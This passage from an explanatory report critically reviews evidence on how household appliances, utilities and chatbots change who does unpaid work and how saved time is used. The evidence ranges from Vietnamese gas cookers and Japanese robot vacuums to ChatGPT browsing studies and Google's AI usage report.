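Here G is 1 if the home has a gas cooker and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting the second line from the first removes c and anything else that adds equally to both spouses' hours, such as a large house or a shared taste for tidiness. This leaves δ, the gap in a home without the cooker, and β, the extra gap in a home with one. The method can show who in a couple does less work in homes with a machine, but not whether the couple as a whole saves time.

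In homes with none of the three appliances in the main model, wives did about 59 minutes more housework a day than husbands, after adjustment for age, health and paid work. The gap was 16.9 minutes wider in homes with a gas cooker and 16.4 minutes wider in homes with a microwave, but no wider in homes with a vacuum cleaner. Within each quarter of the income distribution, the gap was 10 to 15 minutes wider in homes with a gas cooker, so income differences probably account for part of the 16.9 minutes.

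Vu attributes much of the wider gap to husbands who did no housework at all. About 70 percent of husbands did some housework in homes with a gas cooker, compared with 76 percent in homes without one. Nearly all wives did some in both kinds of home. Without gas, a man might collect and chop firewood, so the cooker could have replaced his chore and left hers, as Cowan argued iron stoves did in America. But even among couples where both spouses did some housework, the gap was 11.8 minutes wider with a gas cooker, so other causes must have contributed. Vu suggests that women with gas cookers may prepare more dishes for each meal.

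The firewood explanation works less well for other appliances. When Vu tested them one at a time, the gap was also about 15 minutes wider in homes with a freezer and 20 minutes wider in homes with a washing machine. Homes with one of these appliances often have the others, and the appliances are probably more common in places where there is less wood to chop and less water to carry. The household constant can't remove the effect of these differences between places, because they affect husbands and wives unequally.

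A second set of estimates, adjusted for province, living in a town, and both spouses' paid and unpaid hours, supports this doubt. In these estimates, wives in homes with a gas cooker did 3.8 more minutes of housework a day and husbands did 1.8 fewer, widening the gap by less than 6 minutes. Among couples who both lived entirely on wages, with no farm or family business, the difference in the main model was only 3 minutes, which could be due to chance. Husbands in homes with gas cookers therefore seem likely to have gained a little time and wives none, but the estimate of 16.9 minutes is probably too high.

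### The same people before and after a robot vacuum

The Vietnamese survey covered a single year, so it could not show what happened when a family got a machine. Komatsu was able to follow people over time with the Keio Household Panel Survey, which interviews the same Japanese adults every year. From 2019 to 2022, it included a question about robot vacuums. The model is:

Hours = β × robot + γ × other circumstances + personal constant + year constant + error

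The personal constant removes everything about a person that stayed the same over the four years, such as a lasting dislike of dust. The year constant removes whatever affected everyone equally, including the average effect of the pandemic. The estimate of β then comes from comparing changes among people who started or stopped using a robot vacuum with changes among everyone else.

| Change when a person used a robot vacuum | Range of estimates | In minutes |
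|---|---|---|
| Housework, everyone | −1.9 to −2.8 hours a week | −16 to −24 a day |
| Housework, married women | −3.1 to −4.7 hours a week | −26 to −40 a day |
| Housework, married men | −0.5 to −1.0 hours a week | −5 to −8 a day |
| Sleep on weekdays, everyone | +0.02 to +0.04 hours a day | +1 to +2 a day |

The estimates for everyone's housework and for married women are statistically significant. Only one of the three estimates for married men is weakly significant, and none of those for sleep are significant. The larger savings come from estimates that adjust for people's positions at work, which limits the sample almost entirely to people with jobs. The 4.7 hours therefore applies to employed married women, and 3.1 hours is the better figure for married women in general.

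Komatsu also matched people who began using a robot vacuum with similar people who never did, and again found a saving of 2.6 to 3.0 hours a week. This check used at most 332 yearly observations, because few Japanese homes had one.

The Japanese estimate that married women save 3.1 hours a week looks too large for a machine that only cleans floors. American women spend about 3.2 hours a week on all their indoor cleaning, including bathrooms and dusting. *How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand* reports a separate trial of automated vacuum cleaners in which people's own cleaning time fell by 45 percent. That would be about 1.4 hours a week for someone who started at 3.2. The Japanese data are compatible with a saving of that size, since the margin of error runs from about 0.6 to 5.5 hours.

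In that trial, total cleaning time nearly tripled, presumably because the robots ran for so long. Cleaning standards can therefore rise without anyone spending more time if the machine does the extra work by itself.

Another possible reason for the large Japanese estimates is that people often buy a machine when something else in their lives changes. Suppose a woman takes a job, buys a robot vacuum the same month and cuts her housework from 20 hours a week to 15. If the job accounts for four hours of the cut and the robot for one, a model with only personal and year constants attributes all five to the robot. Conversely, if a new baby adds six hours of housework and a robot bought at the same time saves two, the robot appears to add four.

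Komatsu adjusts for some of these events, including marriage, having children, changes in health and, in most versions, employment. These adjustments don't cover a second baby, longer hours in the same job, a move to a smaller flat or a lower standard of cleanliness. The pandemic could also bias the result if people who began working from home were more likely to buy a robot, because the year constant removes only its average effect. Komatsu acknowledges that the model can't rule out such changes and calls for experiments that assign robots at random.

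The finding on paid work has the same problem. Married women were 5.3 percentage points more likely to have a job when they used a robot vacuum, while men showed no clear change. The robot may have freed the women to take jobs, or the jobs may have given them the money and the reason to buy a robot.

It is also unclear what the women did with the time. The estimates rule out a large increase in sleep, but not an extra ten minutes a night. Komatsu suggests noise may be one reason sleep did not increase much, citing a household that couldn't sleep upstairs while its robot was running downstairs. Some saved time may go to other chores. Komatsu describes Canadian and Japanese surveys in which households with a dishwasher did laundry more often, but the surveys compared owners with non-owners, so they have the same weakness as the Australian study.

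Komatsu's study did not measure leisure or child care. Even if robots caused the whole rise in employment, only about one in 19 of the married women who used them would have started paid work as a result. The others must have spent any time they saved on other things, such as their children, longer hours in jobs they already had, or rest.

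## Experiments and natural experiments with electricity, fuel, water and appliances

An experiment avoids selection bias by assigning machines at random, for example by lottery. Winners and losers should have had about the same amount of housework beforehand, so any later difference in their hours comes from the machine or from chance. A natural experiment instead uses an outside change in access, such as a power line that reaches one village and not the next. It works only if the change affects people's hours through access alone.

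### Piped water in Tangier

For *Happiness on Tap* (2012), Devoto, Duflo and colleagues worked with the water company in Tangier, Morocco, which was offering poor households interest-free loans to connect their homes to the mains. They picked 434 of 845 eligible households at random, told them about the loan and helped with the paperwork. The other 411 could get the same loan but had to find out about it and apply on their own. Six months later, 69 percent of the assisted households had a connection, compared with 10 percent of the others.

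Since not every assisted household connected, the difference between the two groups understates the effect of having a tap. The researchers corrected for this with a method that amounts to a division:

Effect of a connection = difference in average time between the groups ÷ difference in the share connected

Over three days, unassisted households spent 82 minutes fetching water, and assisted households spent 67 minutes less. The difference in the share of households connected was 0.60 after adjustment. Dividing 67 by 0.60 gives a saving of 111 minutes over three days, or about 4.3 hours a week, for each household that connected because of the help. This assumes that the help affected water fetching only by getting households connected, which seems safe here.

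Men gained time as well as women. In households that had carried water from a public tap, men and boys made about half of the trips, and children under 15 made few.

Devoto and colleagues concluded that households used the saved time only for leisure. Time spent on eight leisure activities, including television, walks and visits, was about 13 percent higher in the assisted group. Men in that group were no more likely to earn an income than other men, and the women who headed households were slightly less likely to, though that difference could be due to chance. Children spent no more time on homework.

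Saved time may not fully explain the increase in leisure. About a fifth of the households had already been getting water through a pipe from a neighbour's tap, so a connection of their own saved them no fetching time, yet their leisure rose at least as much as other people's. Some of the time that others saved may have gone into higher standards of cleanliness. A third of assisted households said their home was cleaner than a year earlier, compared with 13 percent of the others, and they took about 11 percent more baths and showers. They also reported having more time for housework.

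The connection nearly doubled households' monthly water costs, including loan repayments, from 11 to 21 dollars. Devoto and colleagues calculated that families were paying about 12 dirhams for each hour saved, more than the hourly minimum wage of 9.6 dirhams. Families may have valued more than the time saved, because the connection also nearly eliminated quarrels over water with relatives and neighbours.

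The experiment also helps explain why poorer households get time-saving equipment late. Both groups could borrow, but few households got a connection without information and help with the forms. A subsidy or loan for home robots could miss many of the families it is meant for if applying is just as difficult.

### Cooking gas in rural India

*Time for Clean Energy?* (Afridi, Debnath and colleagues, 2022) studied 3,000 households in 150 villages near Indore, in central India. The main cook in each household, almost always a woman, did about 60 hours of unpaid work a week. Cooking took almost 24 of those hours, cleaning almost 20 and collecting fuel less than two. Two thirds of the households had an account for bottled gas, but most still cooked mainly with firewood or dung.

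The researchers assigned 50 villages to each of three groups. In one, health workers visited households over nine months to explain the dangers of smoke. In another, they also explained how to claim the government's gas subsidy. The third group got no visits. The cooks described a full day in 15-minute steps before the campaign and again a year later. The analysis covers 2,784 cooks.

The same data allow three kinds of comparison:

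| Difference, minutes a day | Unpaid work | Cooking | Leisure and sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks using only clean fuel, compared with only solid fuel | −31 | −18 | not given |
| Households with a gas account, compared with similar ones without | −20 | −6 | +21 |
| Villages told about health and the subsidy, compared with no visits | −14 | −5 | +9 |
| Villages told about health only, compared with no visits | +4 | 0 | −1 |

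The first two rows compare people who had made different choices, so they are subject to selection bias. The last two come from the experiment, where only the 5 minutes saved on cooking approaches statistical significance. Paid work did not change significantly either.

The experiment tested an information campaign, so the 5-minute saving in the table is not evidence that gas saves 5 minutes rather than 20. The campaign raised the share of households that had cooked their last meal with clean fuel alone by only about 5 percentage points, from 31 percent. If switching saved each cook 20 minutes a day, a 5-point rise would save one minute on average across all cooks, far too little for this study to detect. The change in fuel can't easily explain a 5-minute saving, so part of it is probably chance. The trial is good evidence that advice alone frees little time, but it provides little evidence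 about households that switch completely.

Studies in which more households changed their equipment found larger savings. In a Nairobi experiment that Afridi and colleagues describe, researchers randomly subsidized efficient stoves, and households that bought one saved 54 of 192 minutes of cooking a day. The Center for Global Development's review of 25 studies, *What We Know About Decreasing Domestic Drudgery in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, reports that women spent less time cooking and collecting fuel in all six studies of a switch to bottled gas. Improved stoves saved significant time in only four of six studies.

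The time saved may still not justify the price of gas for these families. Afridi and colleagues valued 20 minutes a day at the minimum wage for unskilled work, which came to about 5 percent of an average rural household's income. Cooking only with gas would cost about 7 percent, even after the subsidy. Some households were already paying more than that for firewood, and the researchers suspect they couldn't afford to pay full price for a cylinder and wait several days for the refund.

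Only the main cook answered the time questions. Other family members made many of the trips to collect wood, and these figures leave out any time they gained.

### Electricity in South Africa

After apartheid, South Africa's national power company, Eskom, chose which places to connect to electricity partly for political reasons and partly by cost. Dinkelman (2010), in *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment*, used one factor in that cost, the slope of the land, as a natural experiment. Power lines are cheaper to lay on gentle slopes, so flatter communities were more likely to get electricity early. If slope has no other effect on whether people find jobs, comparing flatter with steeper places shows how electricity affected employment.

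She studied 1,816 poor rural communities in KwaZulu-Natal, a fifth of which got an electricity project between 1996 and 2001. A simple comparison of communities with and without projects showed no significant difference in the growth of women's employment. But Eskom's lines had been built to serve white towns and commercial farms, and places near them were losing jobs for other reasons. The comparison based on slope suggested that electricity raised the share of women in work by 9 to 9.5 percentage points, from about 7 percent. The estimate for men was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

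The estimate is fragile because it rests on a small difference. Communities on slopes 10 degrees gentler were about 8 points more likely to get electricity. An estimated effect of 9.5 points requires women's employment to have grown only about 0.8 points more in those flatter places, because that difference is divided by 0.08 (both figures are rounded). The same division magnifies any other advantage of flat land. If better roads raised women's employment there by 0.4 points, the estimate would be 5 points too high.

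Bensch, Gotz and Peters (2020) re-examined the study in *Effects of rural electrification on employment* and raised this objection. They found that slope was related to employment even in places without electricity, that it also affected roads, and that it predicted electrification only weakly. Dinkelman had found in her own checks that slope made no difference to later employment among 373 communities connected before 1996, and that her results were similar in communities without a main road. These checks make her result more credible, but a link between slope and jobs in places without electricity is hard to reconcile with her method, so the 9.5-point figure can't be taken as a reliable measure of the effect.

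Dinkelman also followed 38 larger districts through four household surveys and compared each district with itself as more homes got electric light. With the average rise in electrification, people did between 1.3 and 1.9 more hours of paid work a week. The increase was slightly larger for men than for women, though these estimates are all imprecise. Women's wages seemed to fall while men's earnings rose, so women may have been working longer without earning more.

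Families in electrified places cooked less with wood and more with electricity, which probably saved time, but the study has no data on how much time they saved or whether anyone rested more. The basic supply could run only a few small appliances at once, such as two lights, a small fridge and a radio. Electricity may also have raised employment without reducing housework, by letting people run small businesses from home.

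According to the Center for Global Development, six of seven studies of electrification found that women did less unpaid work, and all seven found that women spent more time on economic activities. In one Indian study, though, women spent more time on indoor chores.

### Cheaper appliances and women's jobs

The share of married women in the United States with jobs rose from 33 to 43 percent during the 1960s, while the share of households with a washer, dryer and freezer rose from 11 to 28 percent, according to the University of Notre Dame. Women may have taken jobs first and then bought the appliances with their wages, an explanation Ideas for India discusses with reference to Cowan.

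Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer (2008), in *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation*, used the 1960 and 1970 censuses to try to rule out the possibility that married women's jobs paid for the appliances. They predicted whether a married woman owned an appliance from how common it was among single women in her state. Her job doesn't pay for those women's appliances, so the prediction should reflect local prices and availability. They attributed about a third of the rise in married women's workforce participation to appliances. A 2010 version of the study with the same title puts the share at about 40 percent, or 4 of the 10 percentage points.

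The method assumes that whatever made appliances common among single women in a state affected married women's employment only through appliances. That assumption could be wrong if rising incomes or new suburbs also affected married women's employment in other ways. Employment among single women hardly changed over the decade, which is evidence against a general boom in jobs for women, though a boom may have had little effect on single women if most of them were already working.

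The estimate for Peru is much smaller. Between 1994 and 2017, import prices of fridges and washing machines there fell by about 70 percent relative to national income per worker. Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez-Cabrera (2026), in *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation*, found that both appliance ownership and women's participation in the workforce grew faster in regions that already had more running water and electricity. Those regions probably had other advantages, so the researchers simulated the fall in prices with a model of households. In the model, cheaper appliances raised women's participation by 2.2 percentage points, slightly less than a tenth of the actual rise. This figure depends on the model's assumptions and is not a direct measurement of the effect.

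Employment data alone can't show whether appliances give women more free time. In Peru's 2010 time use survey, women in homes with a fridge or washing machine did 54 minutes less housework and care a day than women in homes without either. They also did 36 minutes more paid work, which left 18 minutes for everything else, including sleep. Men in homes with either appliance did 24 minutes less unpaid work and 12 minutes more paid work than men in homes without. If the appliances caused these differences, two thirds of the time women saved went to paid work.

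### The missing trial of washing machines

The most useful experiment on who gains time would give household machines to randomly chosen families and record how each member spends their hours. A Center for Global Development review found no rigorous evidence of this kind on washing machines or dishwashers. It covered 25 experiments and natural experiments from a 15-year period in low- and middle-income countries, more than half of them about cooking. All of them measured time spent on domestic work, but only about half looked at employment and only one at women's power to make decisions. So even when researchers know a technology saved time, they often don't know what women did with the time.

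At least one suitable trial began. In *Washing Machines, Gender Roles and Female Empowerment in Colombia*, Garcia-Jimeno and Pena (2016) registered a plan to offer subsidized washing machines by public lottery in six very poor neighbourhoods of Bogotá, with 97 households receiving offers and 97 in a comparison group. They planned to record how women and men spent their time and whether their views of gender roles changed. They also varied how many families on each block got an offer, because the offers might affect neighbours too.

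The trial was due to end in July 2017. Its registry entry, last updated in May 2016, still describes it as ongoing and lists no papers or data.

Even with results, the trial could have shown that a machine shortened laundry time but missed a moderate change in total housework, which is a better guide to free time. The smallest change the researchers expected to detect was 0.17 standard deviations in laundry hours and 0.42 in all hours of work at home. A standard deviation measures how much people differ.

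### Meals and laundry in Kibera

In *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor*, Whillans and West (2022) tested what happens when someone else takes over chores for working mothers in Kibera, a large informal settlement in Nairobi, Kenya. The women averaged about 40 hours of paid work and 41 hours of unpaid work a week. For three weeks, one group received vouchers for cooked meals or laundry, a second received the same value in cash (500 shillings a week, about 5 dollars), and a third received neither. The final sample was 1,070 women.

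Pilot work suggested that the vouchers would save three to seven hours a week. To check this, researchers asked women in the trial to rate how much their burden of unpaid work had changed, on a scale from −3 to 3. The voucher group averaged −2.3 and the cash group −0.7. This is strong evidence that women felt a difference, but the ratings don't measure hours saved.

Wellbeing rose, and stress and relationship conflict fell, by similar amounts whether people received vouchers, cash or neither. The researchers had predicted that vouchers would improve wellbeing most, followed by cash. The final wellbeing results were 41 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did, and the stress results were 70 times more likely. The groups did not differ significantly during the three weeks of vouchers either.

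The trial paid all the women, including those in the comparison group, for answering surveys. These payments raised the comparison group's income by about 14 percent, which may have been enough to reduce stress among women whose median savings were zero. Three weeks is also a short time to reorganize a life, and the women who received the services had to collect the meals and drop off the laundry themselves. The trial therefore shows only that a few weeks of saved time did no more for these mothers than modest payments did.

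Price helps explain why poor women seldom buy these services. They cost 500 shillings and saved three to seven hours, or about 70 to 170 shillings per hour saved. The women's median income was 1,250 shillings a week, or roughly 30 shillings per hour of paid work. If the women had paid for the services themselves, they would have spent two to five times what they could earn in the time saved.

Women who ran a small business may have used the time to earn more money. Those with vouchers earned about 340 shillings more than those with cash. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis, after testing many other differences between women, so the result needs to be replicated.

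### How similar these chores are to housework in rich countries

Fetching water differs from most chores in a rich country because a tap at home can end it completely. In Tangier, households connected to piped water almost stopped making trips to fetch it, even though they had to pay for water at home and the public tap was free. People still do part of the work when they use a washing machine, and they may respond to having one by washing more. Time saved on laundry is therefore less likely to become leisure than time saved on carrying water.

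Shopping trips are the closest equivalent to fetching water, because grocery delivery removes a journey much as a tap does, but the possible time saving is smaller. Americans average less than two hours a week travelling to buy goods and services, while the Tangier households that carried water in containers had spent about seven hours a week on it, all members combined.

As in rich countries, cooks in the Indian villages spent little of their time collecting fuel. They cooked for 24 hours a week and cleaned for 20, close to the hours American housewives worked in the 1920s. A gas stove heats the pot faster, but the cook still has to chop and wash up.

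How women use saved time also depends on the local job market. Only about 15 percent of women in the Indian villages had paid work, and 14 percent of the women heading unassisted households in Tangier had earned anything in the previous month. With so few jobs available, women were most likely to spend a spare hour on leisure. In a country where most women have jobs and many could work longer, they might spend more of the saved time on paid work.

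Time savings may also be split differently between women and men. Men in Tangier gained time because they had carried much of the water, whereas American men do little of the laundry.

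## What usage data show about chatbots at home

Unlike the first washing machines in American homes, chatbots create an electronic record when people use them. These records let researchers follow far more people than a diary survey does and compare the same households before and after they began using AI. But the records cover only what happens on a screen, so they contain little about cooking, laundry or bathing a child.

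### Browsing before and after ChatGPT

*The Household Impact of Generative AI*, by Michael Blank, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, uses browsing records from home computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The households let Comscore, which measures website audiences, track a computer in return for free software or similar benefits. The main estimates compare browsing in 2022 and 2024 for 42,886 households. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it was available for only about the last month of 2022.

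The researchers used a language model to label about 160,000 websites as productive, leisure or mixed. Search engines, shops, school platforms and job sites mostly count as productive, social networks and games as leisure, and YouTube as mixed. The productive category is much broader than unpaid work because it includes studying and looking for a job.

Households that started using ChatGPT increased their productive browsing by 71 percent and their leisure browsing by 48 percent, relative to households of similar age, income and region that didn't. But this comparison has selection bias. Someone who loses a job may turn to ChatGPT for help with cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, and the extra browsing would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

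Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that made households more likely to adopt ChatGPT but should not have otherwise affected their later browsing. Their instrument was a household's exposure, the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites where ChatGPT could do or help with at least four of the five main activities. These sites included Wikipedia, the study site Quizlet and the job site Indeed. A language model listed the activities for each site and judged which ones ChatGPT could do or help with. Average exposure was about 11 percent.

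Households whose exposure was one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing also grew by about 4 percent more. As in the Tangier water experiment, the estimated effect comes from a division:

Effect on leisure browsing = 0.038 ÷ 0.025 ≈ 1.5

The published estimate for time on leisure sites is 1.512 in natural logarithms, or 151 log points. Raising e to the power 1.512 gives about 4.5, so households that adopted ChatGPT because of their exposure would have spent about 4.5 times as long on leisure sites as they otherwise would have. The leisure share of browsing rose by about 31 percentage points, and the productive share fell by about 21. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, rose by only 1 percent.

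The researchers conclude that ChatGPT helped people finish online tasks faster and that they spent the time saved on leisure.

### How far to trust the 4.5-fold rise

The margin of error on the 4.5-fold rise runs from 1.1-fold to about 18-fold. The margin for productive browsing runs from a fall of almost two thirds to nearly a tripling, so the finding of no change doesn't rule out a large change in either direction. Among low-income households, the estimate implies a 93-fold rise in leisure browsing, which is implausible for anyone who already used the computer for fun.

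The estimates are also hard to reconcile. Productive sites took up about 55 percent of browsing time in 2021 and leisure sites less than a fifth. If leisure browsing rose 4.5-fold and nothing else changed, a typical household's total browsing would rise by at most 70 percent, but the study's separate estimate for the total is a 3.5-fold rise. Average changes in logarithms need not add up exactly, and the households that responded to exposure may not be typical, but such a large mismatch suggests that the estimated sizes are very rough.

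The method also assumes that exposure in 2021 affected browsing in 2024 only through ChatGPT. Some evidence supports this. In the year before ChatGPT came out, browsing changed in much the same way in more and less exposed households, and the gap in leisure browsing opened mainly in 2024, when more people were using ChatGPT. The researchers also adjusted for the kinds of sites each household visited, so they were not simply comparing families who used education sites with families who didn't.

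Even so, many of the most exposed sites are for students. A teenager who did homework on the family computer in 2021 might have left school by 2024 and now use it for games. The adjustment may not fully remove the effect of such changes, because it uses broad categories of site. The whole estimate of 151 log points comes from a 4 percent difference in leisure browsing, so an unrelated difference of 2 percent would account for half of it.

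The data also miss ChatGPT use on phones. By the end of 2024, 16 percent of the households had used ChatGPT on the tracked computer. Blank and colleagues cite a survey from the second half of that year in which about a third of Americans had used generative AI outside work. If exposure also led people to use ChatGPT on their phones, the 2.5-point difference in adoption understates the true difference. If the true difference were 5 points, the effect would be about 76 log points, or roughly a doubling of leisure browsing.

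The result is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT shifted home browsing towards leisure, but poor evidence of how much.

### What "76 to 176 percent" means

Time on productive sites did not fall and total browsing rose, so the extra time on leisure sites must have come from activities the browsing records don't cover, rather than from time ChatGPT saved on productive sites. People might have finished offline chores sooner. They might also have slept less, or watched a series on the computer instead of the television, which would not be a gain in free time.

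The study therefore infers the time saving from a model of how people usually divide their time online. The researchers used rainfall to see what happens when people spend longer at the computer for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. When rain raised total browsing by 10 percent, productive browsing rose by about 9 percent and leisure browsing by about 14, so productive browsing grew roughly 0.68 times as fast. A rise of 151 log points in leisure browsing should then have come with a rise of about 102 in productive browsing. The actual rise was 1, and the model attributes the missing 101 to people needing less time for each task:

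(1 − η) · ln(1 + δ) = 0.68 × 1.512 − 0.011 ≈ 1.01

Here δ is the gain in efficiency, and η measures how much more of a task people do once it becomes easier. If η is 0, they do the same amount and save time, but if η is 1, they do so much more that they save none, which is the rising-standards case. Raising e to the power of the right-hand side gives about 2.76, a rise of 176 percent. The 76 percent figure assumes that ChatGPT also makes leisure browsing more efficient, by half as much.

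But the study calls these percentages "scaled" gains because they include the factor 1 − η. They would equal the actual gain in efficiency only if η were 0, and the study's preferred settings put it at about 0.84. Without the scaling, 76 percent corresponds to doing tasks about 32 times as efficiently, and 176 percent to about 500 times. Every combination of assumptions in the study's table implies at least 23 times. *AI's big productivity boost?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Blank is a fellow, nevertheless presents 76 to 176 percent as the actual gain.

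A chatbot might make one search 23 times faster, but it is very unlikely to speed up the average online task that much. Either the estimated rise in leisure browsing is far too large or the model is wrong. If leisure browsing rises by only 11 percent, the low end of the margin of error, the model gives an efficiency gain of about 45 percent, which is much closer to the results of workplace experiments.

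### Homework and job applications

To find out what people were using ChatGPT for, Blank and colleagues looked at the other sites that households visited in the same half hour. Households spent about 80 percent of that browsing time on productive sites, 25 percentage points more than similar households that never used ChatGPT. Apart from Google, the sites that stood out most included the school platform Instructure, the design tool Canva, the writing assistant Quillbot and the job site Indeed. Amazon, eBay and Walmart were less common than usual.

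Much of the time saved therefore probably came from studying, writing and job applications. Studying does not count as unpaid work under Reid's test, because nobody can pay someone else to learn for them. Among adopters, the share of browsing spent on search sites fell by about 18 percentage points and the share on game sites rose by 10, while shopping showed no clear change.

The records also identify only the computer, not who is using it. If a teenager finishes an essay early and plays games for an hour, the household's leisure browsing rises by an hour, even if the mother does as much housework as before. SIEPR lists "relaxing with friends" among the ways people used their extra time, but browsing records can't show that.

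### Adoption by income and age

The same records show which households had tried ChatGPT on their home computer.

| Share that had ever used ChatGPT | End of 2023 | Mid-2024 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households | 9.3% | 11.9% | 16.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 8.8% | 13.3% |
| Middle income | 8.1% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 15.3% | 20.3% |
| Younger | 14.1% | 18.0% | 24.1% |
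| Middle-aged | 11.3% | 14.5% | 21.0% |
| Older | 6.3% | 7.9% | 10.6% |

Blank and colleagues describe a widening divide in ChatGPT use. During 2024, the gap between high- and low-income households grew from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points, and the gap between younger and older households grew from 7.8 to 13.5. But the income gap narrowed in relative terms. High-income households were 1.7 times as likely as low-income ones to have used ChatGPT at the end of 2023 and 1.5 times as likely a year later. Gaps in percentage points usually widen at first when a product starts with no users, so these figures don't show whether poorer households will catch up.

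The reasons for the gap differ from those that delayed washing machines. ChatGPT has a free version, so a household with a computer doesn't have to wait for the price to fall. Judging by browsing in 2021, poorer households also had almost as much use for it as high-income households, with average exposure of 10.0 percent compared with 11.2 percent. Lack of confidence or of time to learn might explain more of the gap, but the records can't show this. The figures are two years old, and far more people use chatbots now.

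### What people ask Google's AI about

Newer evidence comes from *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of Google's own records of 14.65 million interactions with its AI products over two weeks in April 2026. To study home use, the researchers took about 10 million conversations from the Gemini chatbot and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and used AI models to sort them into the categories of the American Time Use Survey.

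More than 86 percent of these conversations were about something other than paid work. Worldwide, leisure accounted for 26 percent, education for 21 percent, household activities such as cooking, repairs and paperwork for 11 percent, and shopping for 5 percent. For the United States, the researchers compared each activity's share of conversations with its share of people's time, leaving out sleep and paid work.

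| Activity, United States | Share of conversations relative to share of time |
|---|---|
| Government services and civic obligations | Almost 20 times |
| Professional and personal care services | More than 7 times |
| Education | 5.8 times |
| Shopping and other purchases | Nearly 3 times |
| Household activities | About equal |
| Caring for household members | Lower |
| Eating and drinking | About one eighteenth |

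Within unpaid work, the most common uses of chatbots were researching purchases and household management. Cleaning, cooking and laundry made up a much smaller share of this use than of the time spent on unpaid work. Questions about physical chores were mostly about planning and organizing them. Chatbots therefore currently help least with the chores that take women the most time.

A high ratio doesn't imply a large time saving. If an activity takes up one minute in a thousand, a ratio of 20 means it accounts for only 2 percent of conversations. The number of conversations also doesn't measure time saved, since a conversation might replace an afternoon on hold to a tax office or add ten minutes to a job that someone would otherwise have skipped. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't show whether users saved time or even got what they wanted.

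Use is also concentrated in richer countries. A country with 1 percent higher income per person has about 0.9 percent more conversations per person, and a larger share of those conversations are about household tasks. India is in the second-lowest fifth of countries for use per person, although Indian women do about four hours of housework a day. Much of that work is physical, so wider use of chatbots might not save them much time.

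### An assumed half hour

Iscenko and colleagues estimate that if AI saved people an average of 30 minutes a week on household tasks, the gain in the United States could be worth about $100 billion a year. The figure is easy to reconstruct. Thirty minutes a week is 26 hours a year, and the report's other calculations imply about 266 million adults:

26 hours × 266 million adults × value of an hour = $100 billion

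An hour is then worth about $14.50. The same report's more detailed calculation uses $12.02, a wage the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses to value household work, which makes the half hour worth about $83 billion. The choice of wage matters less than the half hour, which is an assumption. The researchers say there is no definitive evidence on how much time AI saves at home. They considered savings of 0.5 to 5 percent of the 17.8 hours a week that Americans spend on the relevant tasks, or about 5 to 53 minutes, worth between $15 billion and $149 billion.

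They were right to be cautious. The one household estimate they cite from real behaviour is a time saving of 43 to 64 percent, which they derived from the 76 to 176 percent above. They also expect many benefits to be better results rather than saved time.

Women do more unpaid work than men, so they would gain more time if both saved the same percentage of it. Half an hour is about 2.8 percent of 17.8 hours. If people saved that percentage of all the unpaid work in the American diaries for 2025, women would gain 46 minutes a week and men 32. Women would lose this advantage if their percentage saving were less than about 69 percent of men's, which could happen if fewer women than men used AI.

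Some evidence from paid work suggests that women use AI less than men. In a 2025 survey of 5,512 South Korean workers, Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found that men were 6.7 percentage points more likely to use AI for their jobs than women of similar age, education, income and occupation. Among users, men and women did not differ significantly in the time they saved. Blank and colleagues cite a Danish study in which women were less likely than men to use ChatGPT. Both studies cover workers, and women who don't use AI in their jobs may still use it at home. The analysis of Google's home conversations has no breakdown by sex.

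### Time spent on paperwork

Savings on online tasks matter more if those tasks take up a lot of time. Diane Coyle, an economist who advised on the Google study, argues in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age* (2026) that paperwork does. She cites an estimate by the journalist Annie Lowrey that Americans spend six working days a year on government bureaucracy, such as renewing licences, filing taxes and applying for assistance. Dealing with insurers and hard-to-cancel subscriptions takes additional time.

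Six eight-hour days a year come to about 55 minutes a week. If AI halved that, people would save almost all of the half hour that the Google study assumed. Diaries may record some of this work under other headings, such as household management. That would also make government services look more over-represented in AI conversations than they are.

Around half of the conversations about government, legal, medical and financial matters took place outside normal office hours. This could help people who would otherwise have to take time off work to get advice. It could also move paperwork into evenings they would have spent resting.

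Coyle complains that governments have mostly used AI to save the state money rather than save citizens time. She describes watching a friend apply for a passport online in a couple of minutes. A simpler application form saves time for everyone who applies, including people who would never ask a chatbot for help, so it may do more for older and poorer households than a better chatbot would.

Other uses of AI would save money but add unpaid work. In Coyle's example, a British lawyer might charge £12,000 to handle a dead parent's estate, while a chatbot can help with much of the paperwork for free. The family saves the fee, but someone has to spend evenings on the forms. Such shifts could become common. In a comment published with the Google study, Coyle notes that services households could in principle provide for themselves, including child care and food services, grew from about 11 percent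 of US payroll jobs in 1990 to 15.7 percent in 2025. Chatbots could replace only some of these services.

### When AI changes paid hours

AI can also affect free time through people's jobs. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, compared American time diaries from 2022 and 2023 for workers in occupations more and less exposed to generative AI. After ChatGPT came out, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of paid work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week. The extra work came out of leisure almost hour for hour, so time spent on housework and care can hardly have changed overall.

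In diaries from 2004 to 2023, people in occupations more exposed to AI in general worked longer hours and had less leisure. They mainly lost time spent relaxing, socializing or travelling, while their screen time hardly changed. Women's paid hours rose more than men's in these occupations. If those women did as much housework as before, they would have lost more free time than the men.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI encourages longer hours by making each hour of work more productive and easier for employers to monitor. They found the increase was larger where workers had little bargaining power. But 3.75 hours a week is a surprisingly large effect for 2023. A survey in July of that year found that only about 12 percent of employed Americans had used ChatGPT at work. If its use was 20 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations and only users changed their hours, each user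 would have had to work almost 19 hours more a week. Something else probably changed in those jobs too, such as how many people worked from home.

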